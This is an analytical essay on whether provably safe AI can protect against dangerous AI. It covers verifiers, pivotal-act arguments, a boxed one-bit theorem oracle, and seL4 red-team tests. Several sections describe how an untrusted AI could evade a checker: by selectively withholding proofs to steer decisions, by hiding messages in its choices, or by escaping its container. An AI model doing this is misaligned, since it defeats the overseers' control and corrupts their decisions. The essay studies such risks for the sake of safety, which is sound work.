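# Is verifiably safe AI too weak to protect against dangerous AI?

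## The argument, its three claims and the terms it uses

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of powerful AI systems without trusting them. People would act on an AI's output only if it came with a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that its effects would stay within limits set in advance. The idea borrows from safety engineering. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must already make a positive case that a design is safe before it goes into service, and advocates of guaranteed safe AI want at least as much from builders of advanced AI.

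Some of the people who worry most about advanced AI doubt that verifiably safe AI can protect against dangerous AI. They fear that someone will build an AI that escapes human control and does irreversible harm. A safe AI helps only if it counters the unsafe one. The critics argue that any task big enough to do so is too open-ended for anyone to specify strictly, and that whatever people can specify strictly, and so prove safe, will be harmless but no help against a dangerous AI.

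### What the guarantee consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification in every case the model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months but whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release.

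Their alternative has three parts. The world model is an explicit mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that an output meets the specification under the world model.

Suppose a water tank holds 100 litres, and the pump beneath it breaks if the level drops below 20. Each minute an AI chooses an inflow *u* between 0 and 10 litres, and households draw off an amount *d* that nobody controls. In the world model, the next level is *x* + *u* − *d*, where *x* is the present level and *d* can be anything from 0 to 8. The safety specification is that the level stays between 20 and 100. The verifier has to check the largest and smallest possible draws. If the households draw nothing, the tank must not overflow, so *x* + *u* must be at most 100. If they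 draw 8 litres, at least 20 must remain, so *x* + *u* − 8 must be at least 20. The verifier therefore passes an inflow only if it lies between 28 − *x* and 100 − *x*. At every level from 20 to 100, at least one available inflow passes, so a tank that starts in the safe range stays there as long as the model holds.

This check does not depend on the AI's internal workings. The proof would be the same whether a table of numbers or a mind far beyond any human one chose *u*. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasize that their framework applies however the AI was produced, and that a program that checks formal proofs can be as short as a few hundred lines.

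Suppose the households never draw less than 2 litres or more than 6. The model then covers every draw that can happen and some that cannot, which makes it a sound over-approximation. At 97 litres the verifier rejects any inflow above 3, although 5 would have been harmless. This loss is called conservatism, meaning the amount of harmless and useful work a specification forbids in order to guarantee that it forbids the harmful work. But if a pipe bursts and the draw jumps to 30 litres a minute, which the model leaves out, the pump breaks even though the theorem is still true.

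The definition in the 2024 paper is looser than the tank example suggests. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a proof, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, with over-approximation where feasible. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann (2025), who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives the example of a guarantee that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. Ammann stresses that the world model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that places a temperature below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the exact temperature.

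The guarantee also depends on how likely the model is to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will then do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Even if the proof is flawless, this lower bound falls as the number of steps grows. With ε at one in a thousand and *n* at a thousand, it is about 37%.

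The paper also ranks specifications by how much safety each kind would give. Level 3 is a hand-written specification of some limited property, like the tank's. Level 7, the highest, encodes everything that humans might want in all contexts. Nobody is close to producing a level 7 specification, and much of the dispute is about how much good specifications near level 3 can do.

### Two meanings of "weak"

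Calling verifiably safe AI "too weak" confuses two situations. The AI may have too little ability to do much harm even if it tried, or it may be very capable but have a checker that blocks almost everything it produces.

The advocates propose putting a capable AI behind the checker. Ammann has in mind systems more capable than those that could significantly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. Between those limits, she argues, an AI may no longer be safe to talk to directly, because it might manipulate its users or copy itself out of its container. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with her, calls the checker a "gatekeeper" in a comment on her post. The AI may run any computation, but it must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks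 the proof, which takes little computation, and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid.

This matters because much of what critics have written concerns AI with low ability. Such an AI may well be unable to protect the world, but that does not show that a very capable AI behind a checker would also be unable to. To show that, critics would have to add that a checker strict enough to be safe would also block the protective work. There is some reason to expect pressure in that direction. An AI that can choose among many permitted answers can hide a message in its choice, so Ammann proposes limiting how much information the choice can carry. The less people trust the AI, the tighter that limit has to be.

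### The argument in three steps

1. Protecting the world from dangerous AI takes AI too capable to be safe through weakness. This is the power claim.
2. Nobody can strictly specify such a task without forbidding the part that makes it useful. This is the specification claim.
3. The uses that people can strictly specify do not stop other people from building dangerous AI. This is the prevention claim.

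If all three claims hold, verifiably safe AI does not prevent the disaster. The conclusion depends on each of them. Without the power claim, an AI with too little ability to be dangerous could provide the protection, and proofs of safety would not be essential. Without the specification claim, a very capable AI could carry out the large task with a verifier checking its work.

The prevention claim is that even all bounded uses of AI together would leave rival developers free to carry on. A bounded use is confined to one domain, and people can write down and audit its acceptable outputs. This claim is distinct from the specification claim because somebody could accept that no one will ever specify the one large task and still hope that many bounded uses add up to the same protection.

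### Yudkowsky's points and the scissors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, published the best-known version of the argument in a numbered list in 2022. This was two years before the position paper on guaranteed safe AI, and he was arguing more broadly against any plan to avoid danger by using AI only for safe things.

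Point 5 is about the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. People keep asking him why nobody simply uses AI for some task X that sounds safe. He answers that X sometimes takes thinking so powerful that the AI is no longer "passively safe", meaning harmless only because it is weak (the power claim). More often, he says, confining AI to X would not keep a competitor such as Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later when it catches up (the prevention claim). He compares this to building a sponge, which is also passively safe but would not stop the competitor.

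In point 6 he says that a useful AI must be powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act, his term for an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power an actual pivotal act would take. This is also the closest he comes to the specification claim, because the tiny machines that hunted down the chips would have to work in an enormously complicated open environment. But it is weak support for that claim, because he gives the complexity as a reason why an AI that burns GPUs would be needlessly hard to align, and some other pivotal act might have a simpler description.

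In point 7 he denies that anybody will find an easy one: "There are no pivotal weak acts." He reasons that if an AI weak enough to be passively safe could prevent the disaster, people could prevent it now without the AI. He thinks they plainly cannot, since the rivals who would have to stop are about as capable as they are. The job therefore needs a system that can do what its builders could not work out for themselves. This repeats the power claim, and it overlooks work that people understand well but never do because it takes too many expert hours, such as formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how much specialised labour it takes to verify even relatively simple properties of software, and they think that AI short of general human-level ability could take over much of that labour. An AI can therefore change what is possible without being cleverer than its operators. Point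 7 does not settle whether abundant expert labour could ever amount to a pivotal act.

The comparison with scissors comes from *Safe but useless*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily. Scissors sharp enough to cut paper can also hurt someone. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safe, but then they can't cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that defends the design only if someone can name a very useful thing to do by cutting clay. The foam represents conservatism, so it illustrates the specification claim, and the clay illustrates the prevention claim. The entry's example of blunted scissors is an AI that can report only whether a theorem is provable, even though the AI inside may be a superintelligence. So at least here, the critics are considering a capable AI behind a checker.

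Arbital's *Pivotal act* illustrates the prevention claim by comparing AI research to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. The aces are superintelligences, with red for those that turn out well for humanity and black for those that turn out badly. Voice assistants and chess programs are ordinary cards. However many ordinary cards come up, the dealing continues until an ace appears or some card stops it. A card that slows the dealing by 1% makes no important difference. The entry also states the other two claims, that doing most interesting things takes general cognitive abilities and that most interesting goals can involve arbitrarily complicated questions about what people value.

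Arbital's definition of "pivotal act" is wider than the one in Yudkowsky's list. It covers any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and the entry says to keep to this definition so that researchers don't call modest projects pivotal because of some roundabout benefit. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates the term to Arbital in 2015 and says most people probably picked it up from context without reading the entry. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them ten thousand times faster. This doesn't stop anyone from building anything, but it counts as pivotal because it gives the researchers decades or centuries of unhurried work. So even by Arbital's definition, buying enough time can be pivotal.

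### What the advocates concede

The advocates provide better evidence for the specification claim than Yudkowsky does. Dalrymple and colleagues write that specifications become increasingly hard to create as AI systems move into general and open-ended settings. Their example is a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on scattered facts about the world, the word "harmful" has disputed edge cases, and an easier substitute measure may stop tracking real harm as soon as a strong AI optimises against it. They also say that technical solutions are not enough unless they are used worldwide, which is close to the prevention claim.

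Ammann narrows the scope further, to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. When a commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would remain after such limits, nobody in the thread gave a number. Ammann gives a partial answer in her post, which is that each application may be narrow, but total coverage could be wide if people can build many of them with the same tools and methods.

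Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and turned down co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's post, he says he is frustrated that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when the question is whether guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of current and near-future AI when the question is why guarantees matter. He acknowledges that different people often make the two points. Still, the fairest test of the whole approach seems to be whether someone can specify a use that would also reduce the danger.

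### The reply that no act has to be pivotal

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period in several ways at once, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how risky unaligned AI is, and consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy here presumably means readily available resources, such as badly defended computers and easy profits. Together, these steps could greatly reduce the risk even if no single one is decisive.

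Christiano also had a political objection. Many of the acts that Yudkowsky discusses require one AI laboratory to acquire overwhelming hard power and use it for some limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate terms to everyone, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought that ordinary policy work would need unusual luck to achieve such restrictions, but that its chances were still much better than the overall odds of survival that Yudkowsky gives.

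In his reply, Christiano agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that persuading the world not to build it is hard. International coordination, he agrees, has often failed to solve problems of this kind. He also says that he gives no arguments for most of his disagreements.

The reply helps guaranteed safe AI less than one might expect. It weakens the demand for one enormous task, and so weakens the power claim. But Christiano is talking about *aligned* systems, which people can trust with open-ended work, while the advocates of guaranteed safe AI are talking about systems that nobody trusts. Of his three routes, alignment research and persuasive demonstrations have no obvious formal specification. Only the third clearly overlaps with bounded uses, since proving software free of flaws is one way to leave fewer computers badly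 defended.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* takes a position between the two. It keeps the idea that humanity needs a large change of course, but not that a single person, institution or AI system should bring it about. Its example is an "AI immune system" spread across the internet, which many actors could build together. This leaves more room for verified uses, because many modest contributions can count towards such a system.

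*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, from December 2023, lists the speed of AI progress among the main sources of their differences. Christiano expects gradual and fairly predictable progress, with useful systems arriving well before catastrophic ones. The reply also depends on AI becoming good at reducing the danger before it becomes good at causing it, and gradual progress does not guarantee that order.

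People were still arguing about that order in 2026. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats a list of gradual measures much like Christiano's, and one commenter objected that many of them cancel out. The post's author argued that useful skills do develop separately from dangerous ones, since AI companies spend billions on training for particular domains and models improve much faster in those domains than elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that large gains still tend to be general, so that a model trained into a good software engineer also becomes a good lawyer. Another commenter reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow transition, which he defines as one where the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If this second-hand report is right, the forecast behind the 2022 reply has lost some of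 its support.

Part of this quarrel is irrelevant to an AI behind a verifier, because the verifier is meant to prevent harm even if the AI has dangerous skills. But Habryka also says that developers can get good performance from a model much more easily on tasks whose solutions they can check, and that the most needed alignment research consists largely of tasks whose solutions are hard to check. If he is right, the specification claim holds for at least one kind of work that nearly everyone in the dispute wants from AI.

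### Preventing dangerous AI and withstanding it

Verified AI could be worth having even if all three claims are true. The argument concerns prevention, but much of what the advocates hope for is resilience, the ability of infrastructure and society to withstand attacks or accidents involving AI. Dalrymple and colleagues single out water supplies, power grids, nuclear plants and communications as systems to secure. Ammann expects the approach to have strategic value there first, because a rogue person or AI could then do less damage during the transition. Greater resilience would limit what each dangerous AI can do, but it would not reduce the number of dangerous AIs.

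A calculation with invented numbers shows how much better defences might help. Suppose the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 10% each year, independent of other years. The chance of getting through ten years is then 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of catastrophe. If better defences halve the yearly risk to 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 40% over ten years and reaches 64% only after twenty. Halving the risk therefore roughly doubles the time available, but the chance of catastrophe keeps rising over time with any constant yearly risk above zero.

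How the yearly risk changes over time matters more than its level in any one year. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the cumulative risk never goes much above 19%, and many partial measures would suffice. If it starts at 5% and doubles every year, the cumulative risk passes 90% within five years. Yudkowsky expects something closer to the second case, because computing power and know-how spread, and ever weaker groups become able to build the fatal system.

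The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the years are independent. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is either zero or 20%, with even odds, and nobody knows which. The risk in the first year is still 10%, but the risk over ten years is about 45% instead of 65%, because each year without a disaster is some evidence that the yearly risk is zero. A defence that halves the risk from this year's attackers may also do much less against stronger ones later. The figures are therefore not evidence about the real odds, but they do show why "it only buys time" is a weak objection unless whoever raises it also thinks that people would waste the time.

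### Four questions for any proposed use

The three claims are too general to settle in the abstract. A proposal to use verified AI for a particular job is easier to judge, and these are the things to ask about it:

1. What exactly does the proof cover, and which assumptions about the world does it take for granted?
2. How much harmless and useful work does the specification forbid?
3. How able does the AI have to be? If a weak one will do, the power claim does not apply. If only a very able one will do, everything rests on the verifier.
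4. Does success prevent dangerous AI, help people withstand it, or do neither, and who has to adopt the system before it has that effect?

In the water tank example, the proof covers only the water level and assumes that no pipe bursts. The specification forbids a few litres of inflow when the tank is nearly full. A float valve could do the same job, so the AI's ability hardly matters. Success doesn't stop anyone from building anything, but it does mean that an attacker who takes over the AI cannot use it to break the pump, as long as the utility has installed the verifier and the attacker cannot reach the verifier as well.

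## An AI that may only report proved theorems

An extreme case of the argument that safe AI is useless is a machine that can output only one bit. People give a mathematical statement to an untrusted AI that may be far more intelligent than they are. The AI searches for a proof and passes whatever it finds to a checking program, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents this design at the end of a conversation between two characters, Alice and Bob. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on whether its builders can give it that goal and no other. Alice then proposes putting it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link, running it inside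 three layers of simulated computers, and finally limiting its answers to a few bits sent at a fixed time, so that the timing cannot carry a message. Bob still objects that if people ask which of two policies is better, even a one-bit answer could steer them towards a future that suits the AI.

Alice's last change is to ask the AI only for proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks the proofs, and thermite destroys the equipment afterwards. Bob concedes that "this complete system might actually work."

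### What a yes and a no are worth

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The checker compares every line with the rules. If the axioms are sound, no such list exists for a false statement, so even a hostile superintelligence cannot submit a proof of one that would pass. Nobody has a comparable procedure for checking the answer to "which policy is better?", which is why Bob accepts the theorems but not the policy question.

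A yes is still only as reliable as the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean, the programming language used for most recent computer-checked mathematics, accept a false proof. An AI that was the first to find such a bug could get a yes for any statement, including false ones.

A no is much less informative than a yes. The statement may be false, or true but unprovable in ZF. The AI may also have failed to find a proof, or found one and withheld it. Suppose engineers ask whether designs A and B each resist a certain attack, and both do. The AI could confirm only B, because B has another feature that suits the AI and that the engineers never asked about. The engineers would then build B. With twenty provable statements, the AI can choose among 2^20 patterns of yes and no, about a million. An AI that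 sometimes declines to answer "can cause trouble anyway", according to a comment under the Arbital entry.

The comments also show how people can get a whole solution from a series of one-bit answers. The oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a given formula. If the AI always does its best, people can ask whether a solution exists that starts with 0, then whether one exists that starts with 00, and so on until they have the whole solution. The same method recovers a proof of limited length. But if several solutions exist, an AI that chooses when not to answer can choose which one people find. The one-bit limit therefore protects people only if they ask few questions and don't let each answer decide the next question.

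### Bob's verdict

Bob agrees that the system might work but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that it could advance mathematics in general, and he replies that people always defend harmless projects as one more contribution to a big pool. Alice says the system could take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. But Bob's objection is the prevention claim again, and even two centuries of mathematical progress wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

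Bob's other argument is that the oracle would do little to speed up research on AI safety itself. He says people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute very rarely know exactly which theorem they want and lack only the proof. If they had owned the oracle from the start, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. This is an insider's estimate about one institute's kind of theory, not a measurement. It is decent evidence for the specification claim within that field, but it has little bearing on fields where people already have a backlog of precise statements and nobody with the time to prove them.

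Alice then asks whether the AI could also suggest theorems. It might, for example, show people the form of a "tiling agent", a mathematical model of an AI that builds successors with the same goals as its own. This rightly makes Bob very worried. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from some definitions, but not that the definitions describe something people should build. Suppose the checker correctly accepts a theorem that every agent of a certain type builds only successors that keep its goals. If agents of that type also give in to blackmail, one of the flaws Bob lists, a hostile system could control them with threats, and every successor would inherit the weakness.

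The danger also depends on how much information the AI sends. A yes to a question that people chose carries one bit, whereas a page of definitions that the AI chose carries thousands. The checker still guarantees that the theorem is true, but an enormous number of true theorems would pass, and the AI's choice among them, which the checker doesn't examine, could be dangerous.

Arbital concludes that anyone proposing a restricted AI should say concretely how they would use it to save the world, because concrete plans tend to turn out either unsafe or useless. One dialogue, written by people who already held that view, can't establish it as a general rule.

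### What the proofs of 2026 changed

Alice's example became real on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified it as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes their procedure, which closely resembles Alice's machine. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The maintainers isolated it in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own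 formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Nobody had to trust Claude, or even understand its argument. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out. The main difference from the oracle is that the whole proof is public and mathematicians intend to study it for ideas, which Bob would presumably not have approved of. If the AI had just one free choice between two options per line, the proof's 17 million lines could hide a message of about two megabytes, though there is no sign that they do.

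The proof has a large effect within mathematics because many results depended on assuming the hypothesis was true, as Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* explains. It has so far changed very little outside mathematics. According to the Understanding AI newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will carry over to other areas. Engineers had not been waiting for the proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if a generalised form of the hypothesis holds. But mathematicians have had a fast test that needs no such assumption since 2002, and everyday software uses quicker randomised tests with a negligible chance of error.

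The proof may matter most as evidence of how capable AI has become. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". It adds that AI's ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. On Yudkowsky's view, the proof is considerable evidence of the danger, even though Bob dismissed it as useless for protection.

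Two other results of the same autumn had even less effect on daily life:

- **VP ≠ VNP.** In November, as Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, mentions, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had found a proof of this algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP conjecture. The theorem is that nobody can compute a certain quantity, the permanent of a table of numbers, with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications once the table is large. Designers of algorithms had assumed as much for decades. The theorem does not make any encryption provably secure either, because that would take a statement about typical instances of one particular problem and about every method of attack.
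- **Fermat's Last Theorem.** Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the computer-checked version that Anthropic published in September added no new fact. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, says that the result tells us nothing about mathematics.

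Buzzard's remark is fair, but the Fermat proof may have the clearest practical consequence of all these results. The achievement was completing a huge amount of careful formal work in less than two weeks. Dalrymple and colleagues say verified software is rare because that kind of labour is scarce.

Bob's prediction about the Riemann hypothesis has held up well in the few weeks available to test it. AI answered several of the major predetermined questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and none of the answers made a dangerous AI harder to build.

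### Mathematics about keys that people use

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting messages and signing documents. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make the public part of a key. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents working with cryptographers found two ways to make attacks on old 1024-bit keys cheaper, while keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) says that forging a signature became 1,600 times cheaper than with the best earlier attack, provided the attacker controls at least about half of the signed block. It also says that for someone attacking many keys of the same length at once, the average cost of each further key fell by a factor of 30.

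On 30 November Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind lattice-based cryptography, the basis of two standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the company is now somewhat less confident in those standards over the long run, and that outside cryptographers see a very large gap between the theoretical result and a practical attack. Two days after the announcement, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption.

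This mathematics reached government policy in only days because it concerned particular objects that people rely on. The Riemann hypothesis is far deeper, but experts quoted in The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* caution that breakthroughs of its kind may give no practical way to break RSA unless someone also finds a fast way to recover the two primes.

A version of the oracle could have delivered some of the benefit. A checker could ask the AI to forge a signature under a test key, output 1 if the forgery is valid, and then destroy it. Defenders would learn that they must retire keys of that type, while attackers would learn only that an attack exists. Bob overlooks this protective use of a single bit from an untrusted AI. However, a 0 would not show that the keys are safe, because an AI that hoped to use the attack later would withhold the forgery.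 Even a 1 would only improve resilience. Replacing weak keys makes it harder for a rogue AI to impersonate a bank or a software vendor, but it does not stop laboratories from building such an AI.

### Correct programs and the statements people can write

The best answer to Bob is that "this program meets this specification" is also a theorem. Alice could have asked the oracle about the software that runs a hospital or a bank, which would have been an ordinary use of the tool. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts that Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, and that its use in mathematics came later. A reader commenting on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) calls applying such proofs to security "an enormous, juicy, sweet spot", and notes that Google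 and Amazon have used related methods to find bugs for well over a decade.

If the reply is right, the oracle's value depends on what statements people can write for it. People can formally state that a program stops on every input and returns the same list in alphabetical order, but they can't currently state that running an AI will harm nobody, because they have no formal definition of harm they would rely on. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to judge whether it is the right statement. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis because number theorists agree on the statement. Alignment research has almost no agreed statements of this kind, and Bob is still right about this.

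The reply also has a drawback that Alice doesn't mention. One bit is enough to confirm that a program people wrote themselves is correct. But if they want the AI to write the program, a yes confirms only that a correct program exists, and they have to let the program out of the box to run it. Many different verified programs can meet the same specification, so the AI regains some of the freedom that the one-bit rule took away, unless the specification allows only one answer.

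### A theorem about AI systems that never err

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. Whether this settles the dispute in the critics' favour, as it first seems to, depends on how the paper defines those three terms.

An AI system, in their sense, takes an instance of a task and either solves it or answers "don't know". It is safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is safe, for whatever reason. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has a nonzero chance of solving each instance to which a human has a provably correct solution. A single instance that humans can easily solve and the system never can is enough to disqualify it.

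The proof constructs such an instance. Suppose a system *A* judges whether programs always stop, and assume for simplicity that *A* itself always finishes and uses no randomness. Let *G* be a program that runs *A* on *G*'s own code. If *A* answers that *G* always stops, *G* enters an endless loop. If *A* answers anything else, *G* stops at once. The first answer would be false, and a safe system never gives a false answer, so *A* must answer something else, and *G* stops. This is a short proof that *G* stops for anyone who accepts that *A* is safe, but *A* can never give that answer. The full theorem drops the simplifying assumptions. The argument is related to Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of axioms leaves some true statements unproved.

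Patching *A* to handle *G* doesn't help, because the same recipe yields a new program that the patched system can't handle. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network. In the network version, establishing that no route exists takes a safe and trusted system almost as many steps as the network has points, although humans have a proof of fixed length. The paper also loosens the definition of safety to let the system give probabilities, as long as each is within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system that always finishes, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it.

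The provability oracle meets the paper's definition of safety if ZF is sound and a 0 is read as "don't know". It also has the predicted blind spot. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. People who rely on the oracle must therefore believe that ZF is consistent, which the oracle will never confirm.

This is a real limit, but it is little evidence about whether verified AI can protect anyone. The human outperforms *A* only because the human may assume that *A* is safe, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. They also write that a system subject to the theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Nor does their result, they write, rule out combining safety, trust and general ability under looser definitions that would be useful in practice. Under a looser definition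 of general ability, for instance, a system could qualify if it did everything people need and failed only on puzzles about itself. A power company has no obvious need for a program like *G*. Their definition of safety is also narrow in a way that favours the AI, since a system that never makes a false claim counts as safe even if it withholds every helpful answer for its own purposes.

They do suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system they are about may not be far-fetched once such systems have general-purpose abilities. Such a program would most likely appear in a verifier that has to approve its own replacement. The verifier would have to determine whether the new version will ever accept a false proof, which is close to the kind of question that *A* cannot answer about itself. Alice's tiling agents were supposed to solve the same problem.

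## Software proved free of exploitable flaws

A statement about a program can be as precise as one about prime numbers, and proving it is useful to far more people. Attackers often take over computers by exploiting mistakes in code, and a proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes for every input an attacker might send. Software security is the strongest case for advocates of verifiably safe AI. Researchers have written such proofs for decades, professional attackers have tested some of the resulting software, and AI has recently made the proofs much easier to produce.

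### What a proof about a program covers

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A missing check let attackers read secret keys from a server's memory. In simplified form, a client sends a short message and states its length, and the server sends the message back. If the message has 16 bytes but the client states its length as 60,000, the server returns the 16 bytes and then almost 60,000 more from neighbouring memory.

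To rule this out by proof, a programmer states next to the code that every position the program reads must lie inside the message. A verifier combines the code and this condition into a formula, which here amounts to "for every true length *L* and every stated length *n*, the program reads only the first *L* bytes". The formula is false when *L* is 16 and *n* is 60,000, so the verifier rejects the program, whereas a tester would have had to think of trying a false length. If the programmer adds a line that refuses any request with *n* greater than *L*, the formula holds for all values and the verifier accepts the program.

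That condition excludes one kind of mistake, whereas functional correctness is much stronger and means that the program does only what its specification permits. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the machine. Its developers wrote an abstract description of what the kernel should do and proved, in stages, that the C code does nothing else. The proof rules out, for example, reading past the end of a message, which the description never permits.

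Proving the kernel correct took far more work than writing it. Fisher and her co-authors give about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. The team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct, and nine more on the tools. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) gives about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, presumably because it leaves out proofs that the team added later. Those proofs show that programs can't get around the kernel's access controls, that the kernel can keep two programs from influencing each other, and that the machine code means the same as the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

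The specification forbids very little useful work. Passing a message between programs takes 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on an unverified rival. Verified programs do tend to have fewer features and speed optimisations, but that is because proving each addition correct takes more labour.

### Attackers with the source code and six weeks

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested whether such proofs keep real attackers out. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. DARPA hired professional attackers, the "red team", and gave them six weeks with each vehicle, its documentation and its source code. Before the researchers had changed anything, the red team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, crash its operator's computer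 and take control of the aircraft.

Sixteen months later the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of new code. The researchers had proved that this code never misuses memory, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The red team had another six weeks and found no way to break in by radio.

The next phase is more relevant to AI. The researchers put seL4 on the aircraft's mission computer and divided the computer into two partitions, one for the critical code and one for two unverified programs, Linux and a camera application. They gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so it could run anything there. The red team broke the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. On the helicopter, the safety pilot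 noticed no difference in handling.

seL4's proof assumes nothing about who wrote the code in the partition or how clever they were. It would apply equally to a hostile AI, which would have to find a route that the theorem doesn't cover.

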